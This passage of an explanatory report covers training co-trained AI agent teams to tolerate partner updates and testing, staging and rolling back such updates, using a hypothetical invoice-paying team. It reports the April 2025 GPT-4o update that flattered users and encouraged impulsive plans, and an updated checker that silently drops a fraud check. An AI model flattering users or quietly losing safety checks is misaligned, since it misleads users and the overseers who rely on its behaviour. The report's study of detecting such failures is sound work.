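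Tolerance doesn't lower the agent's score with A-partners here because the agent tries the old convention first. If it had trained with equal numbers of A-partners and B-partners, it would have had no reason to start with A and would average 95 with either.

Wang and colleagues, who compared teams in StarCraft II and a chase game, developed a method called POAM for several agents that must adapt together. They use a small game to show why it isn't enough to train one adaptable agent and copy it. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one of them chooses 1. One agent is outside the developer's control and chooses 1 a third of the time. If the developer gives the other two the same policy, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one of the two always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins 2/3 of the time. Similarly, when an update changes one member of a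 large team, the remaining agents may have to divide the work of adapting.

A POAM agent has a network that summarises what the agent has seen so far in an episode, and the agent uses this summary to choose its actions. During training, the network learns to predict what the agent's teammates observe and do. In each training episode, a random number of POAM agents played alongside members of five teams, each trained with a different algorithm.

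POAM ended with higher returns than the same training without teammate prediction in three of five tasks, and about the same returns in the other two. Both methods did worse with partners from new training runs than with familiar partners, but POAM kept a significant lead in the same three tasks. Many language-model teams have members with very different roles, and Wang and colleagues note that POAM may not suit such teams because all its agents share one network.

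Training with varied partners doesn't always help agents tolerate a new teammate. LeRoy and Kolb gave every agent in their drone game three policies, each learned by a different algorithm, and picked one at random for each episode. When they later replaced one agent with one the others hadn't trained with, the teams trained this way averaged 174.5 points, compared with 129.4 for teams with ordinary independent training. The standard deviations were 180.3 and 153.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The teams with rotated policies had also scored 28 points more before the swap, so even a real difference might partly reflect better play in general. Rotating policies took three times as many training steps.

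### When both partners adapt

Two adaptable agents can fail to coordinate because both adapt. In the ten-round lever game, if one agent starts with A, the other starts with B, and both change levers after each miss, they will miss in every round. An agent trained only with stubborn partners learns to follow, and two followers may never settle on the same choice.

Biswas and colleagues address this with nested training in their Overcooked game with three salads. They start with simple cooks that each make one fixed salad. A second group trains against these and learns to wait and see which salad the partner is making. The final agent then trains against frozen copies of the second group. Since its partners tend to wait, it learns to commit to a salad first, which it did in 80% of episodes. The final agent and its partners never train at the same time, so they cannot develop a private signal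 together.

They trained six network designs this way and also by each design's original method, then tested them with new partners of the kind that waits. Every design succeeded more often when trained this way, with success rates of 68% to 92%, compared with 35% to 63% under the original methods. In a study with 25 people, the nested agent completed a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest competing method. The new computer partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones, so the results with people are better evidence that the agent can handle strangers.

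*ConventionPlay* trains an agent to decide whether to lead or follow. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many pairs of agents separately and record how well each agent plays with every other.
2. Group agents with similar patterns of scores, and treat each group as a convention.
3. Train a set of adaptable partners, each of which can follow several of these conventions but not all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners.

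Some conventions yield higher rewards than others, so the final agent learns to try a better one and see whether its partner follows. If the partner doesn't, the agent adopts the partner's convention. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, it kept trying for three to six steps, while agents trained with most other methods switched within one to three.

The table compares it with the best of seven alternatives in each case, in versions of the tasks where some conventions pay more than others. The scores are normalised returns:

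| Task | Fixed partners, best alternative | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners, best alternative | Adaptable partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions over 20 trials | 41.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 66.0 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| Manufacturing an object | 81.3 | 74.3 | 53.8 | 75.1 |

*ConventionPlay* reports a performance loss of no more than 5% with fixed partners, but the loss in the manufacturing task was 7 points. An updated agent with frozen weights and one fixed habit is a fixed partner, so trying to lead it would only waste time. Leading is useful if the updated agent can change its behavior during an episode.

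### Training against a worse version of the partner

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* introduces SRPO, which doesn't need a collection of partners. While an agent trains, an adversary takes its partner's place and tries to lower the agent's return. The adversary pays a penalty for acting differently from the real partner. The agent therefore maximises

min over p of [U(π, p) + KL(p, partner) / τ]

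Here π is the agent's policy, p is the adversary's policy, and U is the agent's return when paired with the adversary. The number τ sets how cautious the agent is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the real partner's behavior is so large that the adversary copies the partner, and training is ordinary. When τ is very large, the agent trains with almost the worst possible partner.

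The paper's simplest example has two agents that each decide whether to work. Both receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and working costs the worker 0.4. Suppose the partner works 95% of the time. An agent that also works earns 0.6 for certain, while one that stays idle earns 0.95 on average, so ordinary training favours idleness. With τ set to 5, the adversary stays idle 89% of the time, and the value of the formula for an idle agent falls to

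−(1/5) · ln(0.95e⁻⁵ + 0.05) ≈ 0.58

This is below 0.6, so the cautious agent works. The paper proves that in symmetrical two-player games of this kind, enough caution removes any given amount of free-riding, where one agent leaves the effort to the other. Free-riding matters for updates because an idle agent can't make up for it when an update makes the partner doing all the work worse at it.

Free-riding also appeared in trained agents. In a kitchen game where each cook received a small individual penalty for moving, ordinary training always produced one cook that worked and one that avoided moving. Two idle cooks from different runs achieved little together. With SRPO, both cooks worked, and they scored higher than the ordinary pairs even with their own training partners. Because the penalty was not shared, these kitchen teams only loosely fit the definition of co-training. In a game where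 two chasers catch a runner, SRPO agents scored slightly lower than ordinarily trained agents when paired with their training partners, but higher when paired with strangers. In a small version of Hanabi, SRPO agents still scored lower with strangers than with training partners, but the drop was smaller than under ordinary training.

The paper also applied SRPO to language models. Two agents answer a school mathematics problem separately, then read both answers and revise their own, twice. Models of four sizes trained this way, and each then debated with a model of another size. The table shows how often both agents finished with the right answer:

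| Sizes of the two models (billions of parameters) | Ordinary training (%) | SRPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 13.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |

SRPO scored higher in all six pairings, but most gains were small and the paper reports no margins of error for the scores. Its headline gain of 19.27% is relative to the ordinary score and corresponds to the 13.7-point gain in the table. Strangely, the 4-billion-parameter model did better with the smallest model than with the 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest model may have adopted its partner's answers, which raises the score whenever the partner is right.

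A harder test paired each trained model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained to debate. This time, only the trained model's answers counted. SRPO raised accuracy from 58.7% to 67.1% for the 0.6-billion model and from 55.2% to 63.2% for the 3-billion model, but by less than 3 percentage points for the other two. Accuracy before the debate was similar under both kinds of training, so SRPO probably made the models better at handling a partner's mistakes, not better at mathematics.

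### What tolerance costs

Whether a lower peak score is worth accepting depends on how often partners change. If a method loses l points with the original partner and gains g with a changed one, it raises the average score when the share of games with changed partners is above l / (l + g). For other-play added to SAD in Hanabi, that share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 12.80), or 0.3%. For off-belief learning it is about 14%, if separate runs work together as well as the theory predicts. Both figures treat the changed partner as if the two agents had never trained together. A small edit would do less harm to a team trained without the method, so the gain would be smaller and the required share higher.

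The loss can be much larger. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their method in which only one adaptable agent ever joined a team. In the battle of ten soldiers against eleven, a team made up entirely of copies of this agent scored 12.2 out of 20, while most teams from ordinary joint training scored more than 19. When the agent was mixed with those teams, it averaged 15.9, which was lower than any of them averaged when mixed with each other. In the chase game, however, it averaged 9.1 points with unfamiliar teammates, while none of the ordinary teams exceeded 4.4. A method's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

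Training a population of partners also takes a lot of computing. Each training run in those experiments lasted between 12 and 48 hours, and the developer needs many runs before the tolerant agents can start learning. SRPO needs no population and took about as long as ordinary training with the same amount of experience. But its caution setting, τ, was 10 for the debates and 0.01 for Hanabi, so a developer would have to find a suitable value for each task.

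The greatest risk is that the training partners don't resemble the teammate after its future update. The designs that Biswas and colleagues trained by their original methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that never adapt, but much less often with partners that do. In the manufacturing task of *ConventionPlay*, the method that scored best with fixed partners scored 81.3 with them but only 2.9 with adaptable ones, because the two agents kept waiting for each other to commit.

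### Is an edited partner a stranger?

An agent that can work with strangers can plausibly also cope with a slight change in a familiar partner if it was trained to avoid conventions, because the change then has less to break. This is less clear if the agent was trained to recognise conventions.

Suppose an agent has trained with two kinds of partner. The first kind uses ten signals with their usual meanings, and the second reverses all ten, so the agent can tell them apart from a single signal. If a developer edits a partner of the first kind so that it reverses only one signal, the agent will probably see an unchanged signal first and treat the partner as the first kind. It will then misread the reversed signal, although it would have read that signal correctly from a new partner that reversed all ten. POAM's predictions usually become more confident as an episode goes on, which helps with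 familiar types but could make this mistake harder to correct. Adding lightly edited copies of each agent to the training partners might help.

SRPO fits the problem better because its adversary is a modified version of the actual partner. The adversary could learn a rare reversal, such as that of the overheating warning. With τ at 10, reversing that warning would give the adversary a penalty of about 0.45 each time the machine overheated, and would lower the team's score by about 8.8 points. But the adversary can learn this only if training includes enough overheating machines. The penalty also becomes infinite for any action the real partner never takes, so training doesn't prepare the agent for an update that introduces a new action.

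None of these experiments tested an edited former partner. Even LeRoy and Kolb, who replaced one member of a trained team, used a replacement from a separate run. The procedure of Stone and colleagues could fill this gap if the tester, after removing a member, put back an edited copy of it instead of an unfamiliar agent. The tester could run this on an ordinary team and on one trained for tolerance, and compare each team's scores before and after the swap to see whether the training reduced the loss.

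## How should an update be tested and released?

No one appears to have tested a complete release procedure on a team of agents trained together. The procedure below draws on research with single models, simulated robots and human users, and on practices that AI companies describe. Much of it is therefore untested on such teams.

A hypothetical company uses three language models, trained together for a shared reward, to pay its suppliers' invoices. A planner decides which records to look up, a worker fills in a payment form, and a checker approves the payment or sends the form back with a comment. The team processes 2,000 invoices a day and gets 90% right. The developer has a new checker that makes better decisions than the current one when tested alone.

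### What do the other agents rely on?

The developer starts by reading records of the team at work and listing what the planner and worker get from the old checker. The list should include the format of the checker's comments, the mistakes it catches and the mistakes it corrects itself. For example, the records might show that the worker often leaves the tax code blank because the checker's comments supply it, and that the worker never compares the bank account on an invoice with the supplier's record because the checker always does. If the new checker skips that comparison, the company could pay a fraudster.

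A list like this should catch differences in format but will miss any habit nobody has noticed. No experiment appears to have measured how complete such lists are.

The developer also records the exact version of everything in the team, a practice called version pinning. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a release can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as software. The record needs more than a model's name, because a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under that name, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

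### When a more accurate partner makes the team worse

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to people who take advice from an AI system. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, so the doctor may now follow bad advice about them.

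Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updating an AI that advised online workers on whether objects were defective. A worker who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16 cents. Workers could also ignore the advice and get the right answer another way, which earned nothing. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did worse after an update that introduced new kinds of error than with no update, while an update without new errors improved their results.

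The payoffs explain how this can happen. Suppose the AI is wrong only about blue squares, which make up 20% of the objects, and a worker has learned to ignore its advice on them. The worker earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object on average. After an update, the AI is right about blue squares but wrong about a different 15% of objects. Until the worker notices, the average falls to

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

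This evidence is indirect because people, unlike agents with frozen weights, can learn the new pattern of errors.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, C. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the developer gives both checkers the same 1,000 payment forms:

| | New checker right | New checker wrong | Total |
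|---|---|---|---|
| **Old checker right** | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| **Old checker wrong** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, and C is 900 / 920, or 97.8%. The 20 new errors matter most, because the worker may have learned to leave those cases to the checker.

Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower score. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its predictions improved, but C was only 40%.

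### Do newer language models keep their predecessors' right answers?

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong after an update. The rate of negative flips among previously right answers is 1 − C. In all six pairs of successive open-weight models they compared, the newer model had higher average accuracy. But on one set of coding problems, the old model in each of the five main pairs had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new model failed 10 to 17 of those.

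Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied a task closer to the checker's. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, they had successive versions of several language models grade how relevant a text was to a search query, keeping the prompt the same across versions. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a more structured prompt, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer therefore can't judge a new checker from tests that used a different prompt.

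Yu and colleagues say that under the first prompt, GPT-5 mini got wrong 28% of the grades its predecessor had got right. But GPT-5 mini was right too rarely to have kept the other 72%, so the 28% must be a share of all grades. As a share of the predecessor's correct grades, the loss was about half. Agreement with people improved between two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite, but even there the newer model got about a tenth of the previously correct grades wrong.

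### How an average hides a lost safety check

Suppose that five of the 1,000 payment forms contain a bank account that doesn't match the supplier's record. The old checker rejected all five, and the new one approves them all. These five are among the 20 new errors in the table, but accuracy still rises by three points and the compatibility score is 97.8%. Losing this check entirely lowers accuracy by only half a point, which improvements on ordinary invoices easily outweigh.

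The developer therefore needs a separate test for mismatched accounts, with its own pass mark. Each safety check on the list needs its own test, because no improvement in speed or accuracy should make up for losing it.

### Testing with the frozen team

The test that needs the fewest resources reuses old runs. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points in a recorded run and takes everything else from the record. With it, the developer can give the new checker the same forms that the old one received and compare their decisions. But if the new checker sends back a form that the old one approved, the record contains no reply from the worker, so the test can't show what would happen next. *Chronicle* tested the tool on only six recorded failures.

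The developer runs the new checker with frozen copies of the planner and worker to see how the worker replies. This would reveal the problem with tax codes. If the new checker returns a form without supplying the missing code, the worker may send the form back with the code still missing, and the team's success rate will fall.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests and rerunning it whenever the model or a prompt changes. The tests cover important tasks and past failures, and they check for broken rules, such as weaker refusals, rather than for identical wording. The developer shouldn't run only the tests that seem related to the change because, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, a change to a language-model agent does not directly show which test questions it will affect.

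A narrow set of tests can miss the effect of even a short instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction four days after its release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

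Frozen-team tests have the limits described earlier: they miss situations outside the test set and the effects of any learning after release.

### How many tests are enough?

If the new checker rejects every mismatched account in n independent tests, its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of n successes would have only a 5% chance:

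(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is about 0.0099, so the developer can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than about 1% of such accounts. Since p is roughly 3 / n, establishing a limit of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The tests must exercise the check itself. If five invoices in 1,000 have a mismatched account, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The developer should instead create 300 different invoices with mismatched accounts. Running 30 invoices ten times each would not give 300 independent tests. The result applies only to frauds similar to those tested.

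Small changes in the average success rate are expensive to detect. To notice a fall from 90% to 88%, the number of invoices needed for each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). If the developer tests only for a fall, not a rise, 1.645 replaces 1.96 and about 3,000 invoices are enough.

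Giving both versions the same invoices can reduce the number further, because the developer needs to compare only the cases where their results differ. The table shows how many invoices both teams must process to detect the same two-point fall with the same error rates:

| Only the old team is right | Only the new team is right | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 783 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,175 |
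| 10.8% | 8.8% | 3,844 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two teams' results were unrelated, so pairing helps only when the teams tend to succeed on the same invoices. A light edit to the checker would probably leave most results the same and so need fewer tests than a new model would.

Some tests also ignore differences below a minimum size. *AgentAssay* (2026) presents a method for testing agents that reports a regression only if the measured drop in performance is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen threshold. If the true drop and the threshold are both two points, the measured drop will be below the threshold about half the time by chance. Running more tests won't solve this, so the developer should set the threshold lower than the smallest drop that matters.

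More tests won't correct a biased grader either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated series of ten possible updates, scored by an evaluator that could be too optimistic. At the highest level of bias, a simple adoption rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 series. The result was the same with sample sizes of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000. If a language model grades the invoice team, people should check some of the model's grades before the developer relies on a large test.

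### A shadow run on real invoices

In a shadow run, the new checker receives copies of real invoices while the old one keeps making the decisions. The developer records where they disagree. The run can reveal problems that the test set missed, such as trouble reading a supplier's scanned forms or slow responses during busy periods.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow runs on a simulated robot arm with replaceable skill modules, deliberately including faulty new versions. Shadow runs found 40% of the problems detected before release, including every case in which a module kept retrying erratically. Tests in an isolated environment found the other 60%.

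A further experiment compared a full staged procedure with immediate replacement. Under immediate replacement, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% in the last of six rounds of upgrades, while the staged procedure had none. The final success rate was 67.4% with the staged procedure, 72.9% with immediate replacement and 65.5% with no upgrades. On these averages, the staged procedure lost most of the improvement from upgrading, but with only 15 runs the difference between the two upgrade methods could be chance. The modules belonged to a single robot and had not trained together, so the results only indirectly support using the procedure with a co-trained team.

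A shadow run can't show how the worker responds to the new checker, because the worker never reads the new checker's comments. The new checker sees only situations produced by the old team, so the developer can't tell whether a disagreement would have led to a better form or to an endless exchange of comments. Frozen-team tests cover that interaction, but only on the invoices the developer chose.

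### Releasing the update to a few invoices

The new checker should start with a small random sample of live invoices, a method known as a canary release. The developer might send it 5% of invoices and keep the old team running on the rest. Each invoice should stay with one version from start to finish. Otherwise, the new checker could take over a half-finished exchange that the worker had written for the old one.

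Anthropic already does something similar with its multi-agent research system, which it described in an account published in June 2025. Aktagon's summary, *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), reports that the company uses "rainbow deployments", which gradually move traffic from old versions to new ones while both keep running. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that Anthropic avoids updating all its agents at once because that could disrupt their work. These accounts describe the practice but don't show that it prevents side effects.

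*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that canary releases are standard in software but that little formal research covers their use for models when the data are changing. If more difficult invoices arrive at the end of the month, the new checker would look worse when compared with last week's results. Running both teams at the same time on randomly assigned invoices avoids this problem.

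At 5% of the traffic, the new checker handles 100 invoices a day. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 70% would probably show within a day. A fall to 88% would take about 2,200 invoices, or 22 days, to detect, even when compared with the much larger group of invoices handled by the old team. These estimates assume that the developer quickly learns whether each payment was right, but a supplier may take weeks to report that its money never arrived.

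A limited release can also give a misleading result if users like the side effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI had tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the offline tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

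In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. The small trial also relied on similar ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. This case involved a single model and its users, but an invoice team could go wrong in the same way. If the company judges the checker by how few complaints it causes, a checker that approves everything might look like an improvement.

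### Deciding when to roll back

The developer should decide before the release what would stop it. For the invoice team, the rule might be:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The new checker approves a payment to an unconfirmed account | Restore the old checker immediately |
| The success rate is significantly below the old team's at a planned review | Restore the old checker |
| Staff notice odd behaviour although the scores look good | Stop expanding the release and investigate |

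The last row is based on OpenAI's commitment, after the failure, to block releases over such concerns even when its measurements look good. No experiment appears to have established which rollback thresholds work best for a co-trained team. The developer should also set the review dates in advance. Testing for a significant difference every day for 22 days, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, would raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about one in four.

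Tracing complaints to a cause can take time. Anthropic found that three separate changes had reduced the quality of its coding products in March and April 2026. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the bug lasted 15 days despite code reviews and automated tests. Releasing one change at a time would make a cause easier to find, but it takes longer and can't show how later changes will combine.

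Rolling back can require more than loading the old checker. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing the whole recovery procedure, including tool versions, routing settings and any changes to stored memory. In the invoice team, the shared records may still contain the new checker's comments, and the worker could keep responding to them. The release software can also fail. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) warns that a crash during a canary release can leave the trial version running unless the system restores the old one first.

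In Qin and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of rollbacks succeeded when conditions changed after an upgrade. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully restore the earlier GPT-4o, although it first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. If the invoice team's rollback took as long, the new checker would handle another 100 invoices during the canary release, or 2,000 after full release.

Rolling back the update can't recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. During the release, the company could hold payments to new accounts for a few days, or compare account numbers with a simple program that doesn't depend on any habit the agents have learned.

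### Should the planner and worker stay frozen?

If the new checker passes every stage with the old planner and worker, the developer should leave those two agents unchanged. The tests apply only to that exact combination, so retraining either agent would mean testing the team again. This advice follows from how the tests work, but no experiment appears to have compared the long-term safety of freezing the two agents after a release with that of retraining them.

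If the team fails, the developer should first look for a specific link to restore. For example, a short program could return any form with a blank tax code to the worker, if the worker knows how to fill it in when asked. A fixed rule like this worked in Zeng and colleagues' larger teams.

The company could also keep both checkers and send some invoices to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with single models, sending the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk to the older version. Only one of the three cases they describe in most detail showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on a test with just 164 problems. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update. For known risks, a fixed rule such as "send every changed bank account to the old checker" might work better, but Sheng and Lu did not test such rules.

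A further option is to retrain the new checker so that it keeps its predecessor's correct decisions. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss, L:

new loss = L + λD

Here D equals L on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike an aligned swap, this penalty gives the new checker no reason to copy its predecessor's mistakes. In tests on three prediction tasks, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility reduced it more. The method needs examples with known right answers, so it can't protect a check that the training data don't cover.

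Retraining the planner and worker is the most disruptive option. Xie and colleagues' retraining experiments measured task success, so they did not show whether every safety check still worked. Retraining also makes a rollback harder. The old checker has never worked with the retrained worker, so the developer would have to restore all three agents together.
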